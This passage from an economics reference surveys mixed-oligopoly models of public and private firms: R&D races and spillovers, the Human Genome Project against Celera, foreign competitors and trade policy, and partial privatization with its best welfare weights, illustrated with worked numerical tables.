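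They do give one reason to prefer the public lab. A tax or subsidy on research leaves a private winner free to charge a monopoly price, whereas a public winner can sell the discovery at a lower price. In their model, the public lab invests most aggressively when monopoly pricing would do great harm and the discovery would bring later research large benefits that the winner isn't paid for.

### Research that cuts costs

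Some research isn't a race, because several firms can each find their own way to make a product more cheaply without preventing the others from doing so. Models of research outside races mostly cover this kind of work, in which firms first invest in lowering their costs and then compete to sell the product.

In Nett's 1994 model, there are no spillovers and the public firm maximizes output, provided that it doesn't make a loss. Poyago-Theotoky explains that the private firm invests more in research than the public one because it needs lower unit costs to compete with such an aggressive rival. Naseem adds that welfare may be higher with two private firms.

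Whether public firms are poor innovators depends heavily on their aims. Basak and Wang (2019), in *Cournot vs. Bertrand in mixed markets with R&D*, report that Bárcena-Ruiz extended Nett's model in 2008 with a public firm whose objective is a weighted sum of consumer surplus and profits, and found that it could be more innovative than a private one. In their own model, a welfare-maximizing public firm does more research than its rival whether firms compete on price or on quantity. Its marginal cost is still higher than its rival's because it produces so much more.

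Spillovers can reverse Nett's result too. Poyago-Theotoky's survey cites a 2015 model by Zhang and Zhong in which a public firm is more innovative if spillovers are fairly strong. Heywood and Ye (2009) get a similar result for a partly privatized firm that pursues both profit and welfare, on the assumption that all knowledge leaks to the rival.

The most detailed treatment of spillovers is *Public Policy towards R&D in a Mixed Duopoly with Spillovers* (Gil Moltó, Poyago-Theotoky and Zikos), the working-paper version of a 2011 article. In its model, a public firm and a private firm make the same product. A firm that spends x² on research lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx, where the spillover β lies between 0 and 1. The government may first offer a research subsidy. The firms then do their research and, after that, choose quantities.

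When one firm does more research, it takes some of the other firm's sales, which makes further cost cuts less worthwhile for the other firm. The spillover also lowers the other firm's costs, so that firm sells more and gains more from any further cut. When β is below 0.17, the first effect dominates, and each firm does less research when its rival does more. When β is above 0.33, each firm does more research when its rival does. Between these values, the public firm responds by doing more and the private firm by doing less.

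The figures below apply their equations to a market where the most eager buyer would pay 10 more than the initial cost of the first unit. The comparison with two private firms uses the same assumptions, and neither case includes a subsidy. "Research" means the amount by which a firm's own work cuts its unit cost.

| Spillover | Public firm's research | Private rival's research | Total with public firm | Total with two private firms | Welfare with public firm | Welfare with two private firms |
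|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.08 | 2.57 | 2.39 | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| Half | 2.37 | 0.98 | 3.35 | 2.17 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Complete | 3.53 | 0.96 | 4.49 | 1.90 | 37.8 | 32.2 |

The public firm does more research than its rival even without spillovers, because it counts the benefit to consumers. It does even more as spillovers grow, because it also counts its rival's savings. If spillovers are weak, the private rival does slightly less research than it would against another private firm, but the public firm's extra research more than offsets this. Privatization therefore reduces total research and welfare in all three rows, and reduces them much more when spillovers are strong. Gil Moltó and colleagues find that this holds even when the government subsidizes research in both markets, although the private market should get a smaller subsidy.

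That comparison lets the government use both a public firm and a subsidy before privatization, but only a subsidy afterwards. Lee and Muminov (2020), in *R&D Spillovers and Welfare Effect of Privatization with an R&D Subsidy*, consider a government that must choose one or the other. Two subsidized private firms then yield higher welfare than a public firm without a subsidy once the spillover exceeds about 0.26.

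By their equations, with complete spillovers, welfare in the market above is 46.2 with subsidized private firms and 37.8 with an unsubsidized public firm and its rival. Using both policies would bring it to 47.6, so most of the benefit comes from the subsidy and public ownership adds only a little.

Gil-Moltó, Poyago-Theotoky, Rodrigues-Neto and Zikos (2020) extended the model to one public firm and any number of private ones. Poyago-Theotoky reports that with enough private firms, privatization raises welfare, as it did in De Fraja and Delbono's model, which left out research. In some cases the government should tax research instead of subsidizing it.

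All these models take the spillover as given, but firms can often decide how much to share. In *R&D Output Sharing in a Mixed Duopoly and Incentive Subsidy Policy* (Lee and Muminov, 2017), each firm makes that choice, and the public firm shares everything while the private firm shares nothing. *Disclosure of R&D knowledge in a mixed duopoly* (2020) reaches the same conclusion if the firms don't coordinate their research.

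In the market above, the private firm earns 14.1 if it keeps its results secret and 13.0 if it shares them, but sharing raises welfare from 35.0 to 37.8. Lee and Muminov propose to fix this by paying the research subsidy only if both firms agree to share everything. The private firm then earns more by sharing than by keeping its results secret, and welfare rises to 47.6.

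## The public genome project against Celera, 1990 to 2003

The race to sequence the human genome roughly fit Lee and Muminov's model of sharing, in which the public firm gives its research away and the private firm keeps its own secret. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded consortium, and the company Celera were both trying to read the order of the roughly 3 billion pairs of chemical letters in human DNA. The Human Genome Project posted new data online within a day, while Celera sold access to its data.

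The patent race models are mostly about how a public lab changes the effort of private ones. Here the public project was already under way when Celera entered, and Celera's entry seems to have sped it up.

### Two plans for one genome

*Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the public genome project's first five-year plan, took effect on 1 October 1990. The plan came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and the U.S. Department of Energy. The department expected the work to cost about $200 million a year for about 15 years, or about $3 billion in total, and to finish around 2005.

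On 9 May 1998, Perkin-Elmer (1998), a maker of sequencing machines, announced that it was forming a company with the geneticist Craig Venter to sequence most of the genome in three years. Perkin-Elmer would own about 80% of the company, which became Celera. In a trade report that month, Seachrist put the expected cost at $200 million.

The $3 billion public budget was larger than Celera's, but it also covered new technology, the genomes of mice, flies and worms, and work on ethics. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* describes human sequencing as only a small fraction of the total. Celera could also build on what the public money had already produced.

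Venter explained the company's business plan at a congressional hearing in June 1998 (U.S. House Committee on Science, *The Human Genome Project*, 1998). The company would put its sequence data in the public domain at least every three months. It would earn money by charging for online access and analysis tools, selling a database to drug companies, and patenting 100 to 300 medically important genes.

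The plan had changed by April 2000. In *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*, Venter (2000) told Congress that Celera's human data were available to subscribers, including five large drug companies, and that everyone else would get the sequence free once it was complete. Celera had also filed 6,500 provisional patent applications, which Venter described as placeholders from which the company would choose the few genes worth a full application.

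### The public timetable moves

The table shows how the target dates changed.

| Date | Public draft | Public finished sequence | Celera's sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | none announced | 2005 | 2001 |
| Autumn 1998 | end of 2001 | end of 2003 | 2001 |
| 1999 | spring 2000 | 2003 | 2001 |
| April 2000 | spring 2000 | 2003 | 2000 |
| Outcome | announced June 2000, published February 2001 | April 2003 | announced June 2000, incomplete draft published February 2001 |

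The dates are well documented, but the reasons for them are disputed. Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy still gave 2005 as the finishing date in his written testimony to the June 1998 hearing, five weeks after the private venture was announced. He also said that the next five-year plan would take account of the venture. Collins, Patrinos and colleagues set out that plan in *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. It moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and added a "working draft" for the end of 2001, about when Celera expected to finish. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* presented the draft as a response to Celera.

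The public project gave other explanations for its faster schedule. NHGRI (1998), the NIH institute that led the project, said the plan came out of a year and a half of work, so the planning must have started well before Celera existed. Its director, Francis Collins, told Congress, "This is not a race." When the project moved the draft's deadline forward again, to spring 2000, Collins cited the results of a three-year pilot phase, while *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*, in The Scientist, emphasized private competition. According to *Human Genome Research*, a government account, the project had also spent its early years trying to make mapping and sequencing 10 to 20 times more efficient, so a surge toward the end was part of the design.

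Venter told Congress in 2000 that Celera's arrival had given many people on the public side a new sense of urgency. He had an obvious interest in saying so, just as Collins had an interest in denying that there was a race. David Galas, who had once run the Department of Energy's part of the project, is a more useful witness. He told the U.S. House Committee on Science in 1998 that the private plan had already been a useful stimulus to federal strategy, and he urged the project to produce a quick first version. (He worked for a biotechnology company by then, and it would have saved money with earlier data.)

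The public project's move to a working draft is probably the change most due to Celera. According to *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010), the project had previously aimed to produce a near-perfect sequence, and its new aim was to get most of the genome into the public domain as soon as possible. Celera's effect on the 2003 completion date is less clear, since better machines and methods might have brought it forward anyway.

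Some of the acceleration took money. BioCentury's *Celera declares the sequencing race irrelevant* (1999) reported that the Whitehead Institute, one of the public sequencing centers, and its collaborators had received more than $80 million to race through the rest of the genome. Celera's owner, Perkin-Elmer, may not have minded. Venter described it as the country's largest producer of sequencing technology, so it stood to sell more machines if public labs hurried. The race models don't include this unusual case, in which a competitor's owner can profit when its rival speeds up.

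Haste also affected what the public project published. In April 2000 Venter complained that the public data were an unordered collection of over 500,000 fragments, and he warned against sacrificing quality for credit. Similarly, the public institute in Ishibashi and Matsumura's model spends too much on innovations that are too small. But the public project later finished the sequence, so at worst it published a modest result before a better one.

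The two sides ended their public contest with a truce. President Clinton announced the "first survey" of the genome on 26 June 2000 with Collins and Venter beside him, although neither side had a finished sequence (The White House, *White House Press Briefing*, 2000). Holmes (2001) describes the campaign that Celera's publicists built around the event, partly to gain the confidence of investors and customers. The date is therefore weak evidence of which side was ahead.

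### Publishing every day

The public project influenced Celera most through a rule it had adopted two years before Celera existed. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the heads of the largest public labs agreed to release sequence data almost as soon as they had it. In April 1997, NHGRI made this a policy for its grantees, who had to release any assembled stretch of at least 2,000 letters within 24 hours. The earlier American policy had allowed six months, and *Bermuda's Legacy* notes that scientists usually held data back until publication. Labs that broke the rule could expect it to count against them when they next applied for a grant.

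The rule reduced what Celera could own. Customers wouldn't pay for a sequence they could download for free. Publication also made the bare sequence harder to patent, because a patent requires something new. Williams cites the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg's view that discouraging gene patents was one of the rule's purposes.

By 2001, Celera had exclusive data on only 1,682 genes, about 6% of the 27,882 that Williams counts. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, after which anyone could use them. Drug companies knew that the data would soon be free, but they still paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year to get it a year or two early. Venter said they paid because "They didn't want to wait for it."

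In the standard race model the loser stops, but the public lab went on to sequence genes that Celera had sequenced first, which took the prize away from Celera. A private lab that expects this has less to gain from winning, so the public lab's policy could have discouraged Celera from entering. Celera entered anyway, though it stopped sequencing the human genome after publishing its draft.

The rule also helped Celera, which could use the public data while the public labs couldn't freely use Celera's. In January 2000, Celera's own data covered about 81% of the genome, and adding the public data raised this to 90%.

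Public work also helped Celera assemble its data. The public labs first mapped the genome and then sequenced pieces whose positions they knew. Celera used the "whole-genome shotgun" method, which breaks up all the DNA at random, reads the fragments and reassembles them by computer. In 1998 Venter described publicly funded data on the ends of long DNA segments as a framework for linking the genome together. Celera's speed is therefore a misleading measure of what a private lab could have done alone.

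### What Celera's ownership cost other researchers

Celera published its draft in 2001 on stricter terms than Venter had described a year earlier, when he promised to place no restrictions on how scientists used the data. Academics could use it free for non-commercial research, but they couldn't redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to develop a product needed a license. These restrictions came from contracts and didn't depend on patents. (Celera did apply for gene patents, but didn't get most of them.)

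Williams used the restrictions to study how ownership affects later research. She first compared Celera's 1,682 genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in the same year. She counted scientific publications on each gene, recorded whether researchers had linked it to a disease or other trait, and checked whether a diagnostic test was available by 2009.

This comparison is slightly unfair to Celera because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, which left Celera with genes that were less promising on average. Williams therefore controlled for how many papers scientists had published on each gene in each year from 1970 to 2000, and then also for the gene's location. The last column shows the remaining gap as a percentage of the average for all genes.

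| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Reduction with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene, 2001 to 2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 12–15% |
| At least tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 28–35% |
| Firmly established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17–21% |
| Diagnostic test available | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22–23% |

Williams summarizes the effect as a reduction of 20 to 30%. That is fair for diagnostic tests, but the effect on publications in this comparison is smaller once the controls are added. She also calculates from the raw gaps that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more publications and 40 more tests if they had matched the other genes. Controlling for earlier publications reduces those totals to about 550 publications and 24 tests.

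Her second test follows the same genes over time, which controls for fixed differences in how promising they were. Publications on a gene rose in the first year after it entered the public domain and stayed higher. While Celera's restrictions applied, a gene had 0.11 fewer publications a year, a reduction of about 45% compared with the average gene.

The third test uses only Celera's genes, and compares those that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier publications don't predict which group a gene fell into, so the extra year under Celera's restrictions was close to an accident. Annual publications on the two groups soon converged. But the genes released later remained less likely to have a known link to a trait through 2009, and the results are consistent with one more year of restrictions causing a permanent loss of one year of research. (The gap between the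 groups is statistically significant only in some years.)

Academics could use Celera's data free but avoided it, perhaps because they were unsure of the rules on sharing it. One scientist told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share it with her own graduate students. Companies had a different problem. To negotiate a license, a company with an idea for a product had to reveal the idea to Celera, which also developed products.

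Williams acknowledges that some researchers may have switched to other genes. The gap would then overstate the total loss, because the comparison genes would have gained some of the research that Celera's genes lost.

More importantly, her study doesn't show that Celera's entry did harm. She compares what happened to Celera's genes with what would have happened had they been free from the start. Without Celera, researchers would have had to wait for the public project to sequence those genes, perhaps for longer than they did, if Celera's entry sped the project up. Her results better support paying Celera a lump sum and publishing its data, an option she raises. They also suggest that the public project's second sequencing of Celera's genes, which a race model would count as pure waste, had some value. It freed the genes for others to use, though a buyout could have done so sooner.

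### Why a public lab might speed up

Delbono and Denicolò's model doesn't obviously predict what the public project did. In the numerical race based on their model, a public lab working alone chooses a hazard rate of 0.36, but lowers it to 0.32 when a private lab enters, because the private lab is now doing part of the work.

But that public lab doesn't mind who wins. Suppose instead that it values a private win at a quarter less than its own, because a private winner will restrict access. In the earlier notation, the race is now worth this much to it:

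[aV + 0.75bV − c(a) − c(b)] / (r + a + b)

The public lab now speeds up from 0.36 to 0.48 when the private lab enters, and the private lab then works at 0.64 instead of 0.59. (This variant is an illustration built for this reference, not a published result.) The public lab speeds up even if its preference for winning is weak, as long as it values a private win at least about 6% less than its own.

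Concern about access could therefore explain the public side's haste, and the Bermuda rule shows that its leaders cared about access. They also had less public-spirited reasons to hurry. Tim Roemer, the senior Democrat at the 1998 hearing, noted that the private announcement had raised the question of whether Congress should scale back the public program. Scientists who had worked toward the sequence for years presumably also wanted credit for it.

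All three motives would have produced much the same timetable, so this race alone is not enough to tell them apart. If a private rival planned to give everything away, a public lab that cared only about access could ease off and let the rival do more of the work, but one protecting its budget or reputation would still have a reason to race.

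## Foreign rivals and national welfare objectives, 1994 to 2012

The public genome project may have cared who won its race because a private winner would restrict access to the data. A state-owned firm can have a simpler reason to care who makes the sales, because a foreign-owned rival's profit leaves the country. The models of output described so far count every firm's profit as part of welfare, but a national government has little reason to count profit that goes to foreign owners.

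Fjell and Pal (1996), in *A Mixed Oligopoly in the Presence of Foreign Private Firms*, added foreign firms to De Fraja and Delbono's model. In their model, the public firm maximizes domestic welfare, which is consumer surplus plus the profits of domestic firms. They found that the price is lower than it would be if all the private firms were domestic, and that the firms divide production differently. Lin (2007), in *Partial privatization in mixed oligopoly with foreign competitors*, gives formulas for the model with the same costs as the baseline example, so these effects are easy to calculate.

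### Selling below cost

Suppose that the only private firm in the baseline example is foreign, and that all the buyers are at home. When the public firm makes a little more, the country gains what the extra output is worth to buyers (the price) and pays the marginal cost. The extra output also lowers the price of everything else on sale. On the public firm's own sales this makes no difference to the country, because buyers gain exactly what the firm loses. But on imports, buyers gain and the loser is abroad. Per extra unit, the gain on imports equals the quantity of imports, so the public firm expands until its marginal cost equals the price plus imports:

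q₀ = p + q₁

In this example, the public firm's marginal cost equals its output, q₀. The foreign firm maximizes profit as before, so q₁ = p/2. The public firm therefore produces 1.5p, and the two firms together produce 2p. Since the price is 10 minus total output, p = 10 − 2p, which gives a price of 3.33. The public firm produces 5 units and the foreign firm produces 1.67. The public firm's last unit costs 5 to produce and sells for 3.33, but the firm still earns a profit overall.

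The public firm sells below marginal cost because its extra production makes imports cheaper for the country. The foreign firm's sales also fall, from 2 units to 1.67, but this isn't the public firm's aim, since it takes its rival's output as given when both firms move simultaneously.

The table compares this policy with privatization and with a public firm that sets price equal to marginal cost, as it would if its objective included the foreign firm's profit.

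| Domestic firm | Price | Domestic output | Imports | Domestic welfare | Foreign profit | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, price equals marginal cost | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 26.00 | 6.00 | 32.00 |
| Public, counts only domestic welfare | 3.33 | 5.00 | 1.67 | 26.39 | 4.17 | 30.56 |
| Privatized | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 21.88 | 9.38 | 31.25 |

When the public firm ignores the foreign firm's profit, the home country gains 0.39 and the foreign firm loses 1.83. Most of that loss isn't a gain to anyone at home, because the public firm's extra unit costs about 4.5 to make, and the foreign firm could have made it for less than half as much.

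Privatization would reduce the home country's welfare by 4.51 but raise the two countries' combined welfare from 30.56 to 31.25. So whether this public firm is better than a private one depends on whether you count only the home country's welfare or both countries'.

### Letting foreign firms in

Fjell and Pal also asked whether a country with a public firm should open its market to foreign sellers. According to Lin, they found that another foreign firm raises domestic welfare only if there are few domestic private firms relative to foreign ones. The next table gives domestic welfare in the baseline example, calculated from Lin's formulas.

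| Domestic private firms | No foreign firms | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.00 | 26.39 | 28.13 | 29.50 |
| 1 | 32.00 | 31.63 | 32.10 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 36.11 | 35.16 | 35.00 | 35.07 |
| 4 | 40.63 | 39.50 | 38.89 | 38.52 |

A foreign entrant lowers the price, which benefits buyers, but part of their gain comes from domestic firms, and some of the industry's profit now goes abroad. When the public firm has no domestic rivals, there is little domestic profit to lose, and every foreign entrant raises national welfare. With four or more domestic private firms, every foreign entrant lowers it. With one to three, the first foreign entrant can lower national welfare while later ones raise it, so a government that opened the market slightly might wrongly conclude that further entry would also do harm.

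The pricing rule also gets expensive as imports grow. If the public firm has no domestic rivals, it makes 5 units however many foreign firms enter, while the price keeps falling. It breaks even with two foreign firms, but with three the price is 2 and the public firm loses 2.5, which taxpayers have to cover. A finance minister might object to that loss, even though domestic welfare is still higher than before.

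A foreign takeover leaves the number of firms unchanged but still affects the market. If a foreign company buys the one domestic private firm in the baseline example, the public firm starts treating that firm's sales as imports and expands from 4 units to 5. Fjell and Pal found that a takeover always reduces the public firm's profit, which here falls from 8 to 4.17. The acquired firm's profit falls too, from 6 to 4.17. The old owners would presumably want at least 6 for it, and the buyer should offer no more than 4.17, so the sale wouldn't happen unless the buyer could run the firm better or failed to foresee the public firm's response. (That last step is an inference from the example, not a published result.)

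### Tariffs and subsidies

Selling below cost is an awkward way to deal with a foreign rival when a government can also tax imports or subsidize its own producers. In Pal and White's (1998) model, from *Mixed Oligopoly, Privatization, and Strategic Trade Policy*, the government first announces either a tariff on foreign firms or a per-unit subsidy for domestic firms, and then all the firms choose their outputs. Pal and White wanted to know how privatization should affect trade policy, since governments had combined the two in different ways. For example, Russia privatized its aircraft industry and doubled its tariff on imported aircraft, while Colombia privatized its state carmaker and cut the tariff on foreign cars.

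Pal and White found that when the government uses a subsidy, privatization always raises domestic welfare and lowers the optimal subsidy. When it uses a tariff, privatization may raise or lower the optimal rate, and it raises welfare as long as marginal cost isn't too flat and there are more than two private firms.

The baseline example with one foreign rival has too few private firms to meet that condition. The table gives the best tariff or subsidy in each case, calculated for this reference from their assumptions.

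| Trade policy | Domestic firm | Best rate per unit | Price | Domestic welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | Public | 2.00 | 4.00 | 27.50 |
| Tariff | Privatized | 3.41 | 5.85 | 25.61 |
| Subsidy | Public | no effect | 3.33 | 26.39 |
| Subsidy | Privatized | 5.88 | 3.53 | 26.47 |

With a public firm, the tariff costs buyers 4.22, but the public firm gains 3.33 and the treasury collects 2. The foreign firm's profit falls from 4.17 to 1.50. The two countries together end up with 29.00, even less than before.

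The subsidy has no effect on the public firm, because the government pays whatever the firm receives. A private firm responds to it, and with a subsidy of 5.88 per unit produces almost as much as the public firm would. Domestic welfare is then very slightly higher than under public ownership. This is a weak argument for privatization, because the subsidy is larger than the price of the product and the model treats it as a harmless transfer from taxpayers to shareholders.

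The gain also has little to do with private ownership. The government fixes the subsidy before the firms choose their outputs, which in effect commits the domestic firm to making 4.71 units instead of 5. A public firm that could commit to 4.71 units in advance would achieve the same welfare without a subsidy. *Mixed Oligopoly, privatization and strategic trade policy*, a note that borrows Pal and White's title, makes the related argument that the case for privatizing an equally efficient public firm holds only when firms choose quantities simultaneously, and that simultaneous choice is implausible in this kind of market.

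Fjell and Heywood (2001), in *Public Stackelberg leadership in a mixed oligopoly with foreign firms*, analyzed a public firm that commits to its output first. It always produces less than under simultaneous moves, and the price can be above or below its marginal cost, depending on how many of its rivals are domestic. In the baseline example, a public leader with a domestic rival makes 3.57 units and the price is 4.29, above its marginal cost. With a foreign rival, it makes 4.71 units and the price is 3.53, which is below its marginal cost but by less than under simultaneous moves.

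If all firms are domestic and the government pays them the same subsidy, it doesn't matter whether one of them is public. Poyago-Theotoky reports that White proved this in 1996, but the result fails once there are foreign competitors. In the baseline example with two domestic firms, a subsidy of 3.33 per unit leads each firm to make the ideal 3.33 units, whether or not one of them is public.

### Foreign shareholders

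Governments often sell only part of a public firm. Economists usually assume that such a firm maximizes a weighted average of welfare and its own profit, and that the weight on profit rises with the share sold. In the baseline example, Lin's formulas give a best share to sell of 20% if the one private rival is domestic, but only 9% if it is foreign. Selling part of the firm makes it produce less, which reduces waste if a domestic rival produces more in response, but raises the price of imports if the rival is foreign.

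Poyago-Theotoky reports a more general version of this from Lin and Matsumura, who found in 2012 that the government should sell less of a public firm when foreigners own more of its private rivals. (With free entry, Cato and Matsumura, in *Long-Run Effects of Foreign Penetration on Privatization Policies*, find the opposite.)

Lin and Matsumura also found that the best share of the public firm to sell is larger when foreigners are among the buyers. Once the shares are sold, the foreigners' part of the profit leaves the country, so a government that counts only domestic welfare cares less about the firm's profit and pushes it to produce more. Selling a larger share offsets that pressure. In the baseline example with a domestic rival, the best share to sell rises from 20% to about 39% if all the buyers are foreign. The example assumes that buyers pay what their shares will earn, so the country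 loses nothing on the sale itself.

### When several governments do this

The examples so far have only one government, and every buyer lives in its country. Corneo and Jeanne (1994), in *Oligopole mixte dans un marché commun*, had already studied a common market of several countries, some with a public firm and some without. Each public firm maximizes its own country's surplus. Corneo and Jeanne show that this aim can be expressed entirely in terms of exports.

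The reasoning extends the earlier pricing rule. Extra output lowers the price throughout the common market, so the country gains on everything it buys and loses on everything it sells. Where one more unit lowers the price by 1, as in the baseline example, the public firm stops expanding when

price − marginal cost = exports − imports

A welfare-maximizing firm sets its price below marginal cost if its country imports more than it exports, and above marginal cost if the country exports more than it imports. If trade balances, the firm sets price equal to marginal cost, as it would in a closed economy.

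Corneo and Jeanne assume a constant marginal cost and find that the price stays above it and that countries with a public firm are net exporters. If every firm has the same cost, the price cannot be at or below it, because private firms would then sell nothing and countries without a public firm would have to import everything from countries with one. But a public firm would let its country become a net exporter only if the price were above cost.

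Two governments that both look after their own countries don't necessarily harm each other. If two identical countries share the baseline market equally, and each has one public firm and no private ones, trade between them balances. Both firms then set price equal to marginal cost, and each makes the ideal 3.33 units.

Adding two private firms in each country turns this into a prisoners' dilemma, where each government does what is best for its own country and both end up worse off. (Both examples are illustrations built for this reference.)

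| Country A's public firm | Country B's public firm | Welfare in A | Welfare in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 21.00 | 21.00 |
| Kept | Privatized | 21.38 | 20.78 |
| Privatized | Privatized | 21.09 | 21.09 |

Both countries would gain if both privatized because, as De Fraja and Delbono explained, with this many private firms the waste from unequal production outweighs the benefit of extra output. But whatever B does, A is better off keeping its public firm, which takes sales from B's firms. The same is true for B, so neither privatizes. The gain from both privatizing is under half a percent of welfare, and it disappears if each country has only one private firm, since both countries are then better off if both keep their public firms.

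Models differ on how common this dilemma is. *Governments and Producers in Multinational Markets* finds that governments don't always face it, because those that put more emphasis on profitability may have less reason to join a coordinated privatization. In *International Trade and Strategic Privatization*, Bárcena-Ruiz and Garzón model two countries, each with a public firm that is less efficient than its private rivals. If the public firms' costs are in an intermediate range, only one government privatizes, and it ends up with lower welfare than the other, so each government would rather the other privatized.

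Governments that can also set tariffs have another way to shift profit home. *Competitive Privatization And Tariff Policies In An International Mixed Duopoly* finds that competition between two countries leads to less privatization and a higher tariff. If the state-owned firm is relatively inefficient, each government sells less of it in an open market than in a closed one, even though governments normally have the most reason to sell inefficient firms.

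## Partial privatization and the best welfare weight, 1990 to 2020

In 1990 Fershtman found that public firms that the government has partly sold can earn more than private ones. According to the 2024 preprint *The Effect of Mixed Ownership on Competition*, his result holds as long as the state's stake stays below a critical level.

Fershtman didn't give the partly public firm an explicit aim. As Poyago-Theotoky explains, he assumed that its output is a weighted average of what a public firm and a private firm would each produce in its position, and the weight is the government's stake. (One of her formulas for this has the wrong sign, which would make a fully public firm produce nothing.)

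Suppose again that the price is 10 minus total output and each unit costs 2 to make. If two private firms compete, each earns 7.11. If the government owns a third of one of them, that firm makes 4 units and earns 8, while its private rival makes 2 units and earns 4. The rival cuts back because it expects the partly public firm to produce a lot, and the partly public firm gains more from that cut than it loses by overproducing. In this example, any government stake below 60% makes the firm more profitable than full privatization would, so even an owner who wants only profit can gain if the firm pursues something else.

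### The best weight

Matsumura (1998), in *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly*, considered a government that wants welfare. He introduced the aim that economists now usually give a partly privatized firm, which is to maximize

θ × welfare + (1 − θ) × its own profit

where θ is the *welfare weight*. A fully public firm has a weight of 1 and a fully private one has a weight of 0. Ghosh et al. (2015), in *Privatization, Underpricing, and Welfare*, point out that Fershtman put the weights on best responses instead of aims. The two methods give different outputs for the same stake: in the example above, Matsumura's firm would need a weight of a half, not a third, to make 4 units.

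Matsumura found that neither full privatization nor full nationalization is best "under moderate conditions". De Fraja and Delbono's model had already implied that society loses almost nothing if a fully public firm produces slightly less, and gains when private firms expand in response. In the baseline example with one private rival, cutting the public firm's output from 4 units to 3.9 directly lowers welfare by only 0.01. The rival then produces 0.033 units more, which adds about 0.07 to welfare. The direct loss grows with the square of the cut, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to it, so a small cut raises welfare but a large one may not.

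A small step away from full privatization also raises welfare. A privatized firm makes 2.5 units at a price of 5, and each extra unit it makes adds about 2.5 to welfare. The rival responds by cutting its output by a third of a unit, which lowers welfare by only about 0.83.

To find the best weight between these extremes, suppose there are n private rivals. When the public firm makes one more unit, they make n/(n + 2) fewer units between them. Society loses p/2 on each of those, because a private firm's marginal cost is half the price. The public firm should therefore stop expanding when its own margin just covers that loss:

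p − q₀ = [n/(n + 2)] × p/2

A firm with welfare weight θ cares about the fall in price on its own output, but only to the extent that it cares about profit. It stops expanding when

p − q₀ = (1 − θ)q₀

Both conditions give the same output if

θ = 4/(4 + n)

| Private rivals | Best weight | Welfare, fully public | Welfare, best weight | Welfare, fully privatized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 32.00 | 32.14 | 31.25 |
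| 2 | 0.67 | 36.11 | 36.36 | 36.00 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 38.78 | 39.06 | 38.89 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 41.98 | 42.24 | 42.19 |

De Fraja and Delbono's argument that selling a public firm as efficient as its rivals would stop it from overproducing therefore supports selling only part of the firm. With three rivals, a welfare weight of 0.57 is better than full public ownership or full privatization. The improvement over full public ownership is under 1% of welfare in every row, so a government that got the weight slightly wrong would lose little.

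With one rival and a weight of 0.80, the firm makes 3.57 units, the same as a public leader would, because a lower weight has the same effect on the rival as moving first. A public firm that already leads therefore has less reason to lower its weight. *Partial Privatization in Mixed Duopoly*, a later paper with the same title as Matsumura's, finds that selling part of a leader can be worthwhile only if the government values consumer surplus more than profit.

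### More rivals or tougher ones

Matsumura and Okamura (2009), in *Competition and Privatization Policy*, give a formula that covers other cost curves. If marginal cost is k times output and firms care only about their own profit, it gives a best welfare weight of

(1 + k)² / [(1 + k)² + nk]

The baseline value, k = 1, gives the lowest welfare weight for any number of rivals, so the example exaggerates how far a public firm should depart from pure welfare maximization.

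The best weight in the table falls with competition only because the table measures competition by the number of firms. Matsumura and Okamura instead keep that number fixed and let firms care about beating their rivals as well as about their own profit. If each of four firms subtracts a quarter of its rivals' combined profit from its own, the best weight for the partly public firm rises from 0.57 to 0.69.

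More rivals mean that each one makes less and has a lower marginal cost, so society saves more when production moves to them from the public firm. Tougher rivals each make more and have a higher marginal cost, so it saves less. (When marginal costs rise, adding a firm also makes the whole industry cheaper to run, which is why Matsumura and Okamura didn't want to measure competition that way.)

A cost gap can reduce the best weight to 0. In the earlier example, where the private firm's unit cost is 0 and the public firm's is c, the best weight is 1 when c is 0, since the public firm then supplies the whole market. It is 0.83 when c is 1, and 0 when c is 2. Poyago-Theotoky reports that full privatization is never best in Matsumura's model, so Matsumura's "moderate conditions" must exclude gaps this large. The calculation assumes that a sale doesn't change the firm's costs.

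The government also needs to know the market. In *Optimal Partial Privatization with Asymmetric Demand Information*, Ye, Heywood and Hu study a mixed duopoly where only the private firm knows demand directly. They find that the best share of the public firm to sell is often very different from what it would be if both firms knew demand, and is sometimes zero.

### Hiring a manager with other aims

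A government could get the same result without selling any shares if it paid the public firm's manager according to a mix of welfare and profit. With a weight of 0.80 on welfare, the manager would choose 3.57 units, as a partly privatized firm would. Economists call this *strategic delegation*, where an owner gives a manager an aim different from its own because rivals respond to what the manager will do. Poyago-Theotoky credits Barros with introducing it to mixed markets in 1994. The models of delegation and partial privatization are mathematically equivalent.

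The public firm's aim doesn't have to include its own profit. Yi and Wei's *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* considers a welfare-minded planner that gives extra weight to its rival's profit. In the baseline example, a public firm that values its rival's profit a third more than other money also makes 3.57 units.

The calculation of the best weight assumes that both firms predict each other's output perfectly. Yi and Wei instead model firms that reason only a limited number of steps ahead, and find that welfare is highest when the planner reasons exactly one step further than its rival. Giving the rival's profit extra weight can still raise welfare, but sometimes the planner should give it less weight instead.

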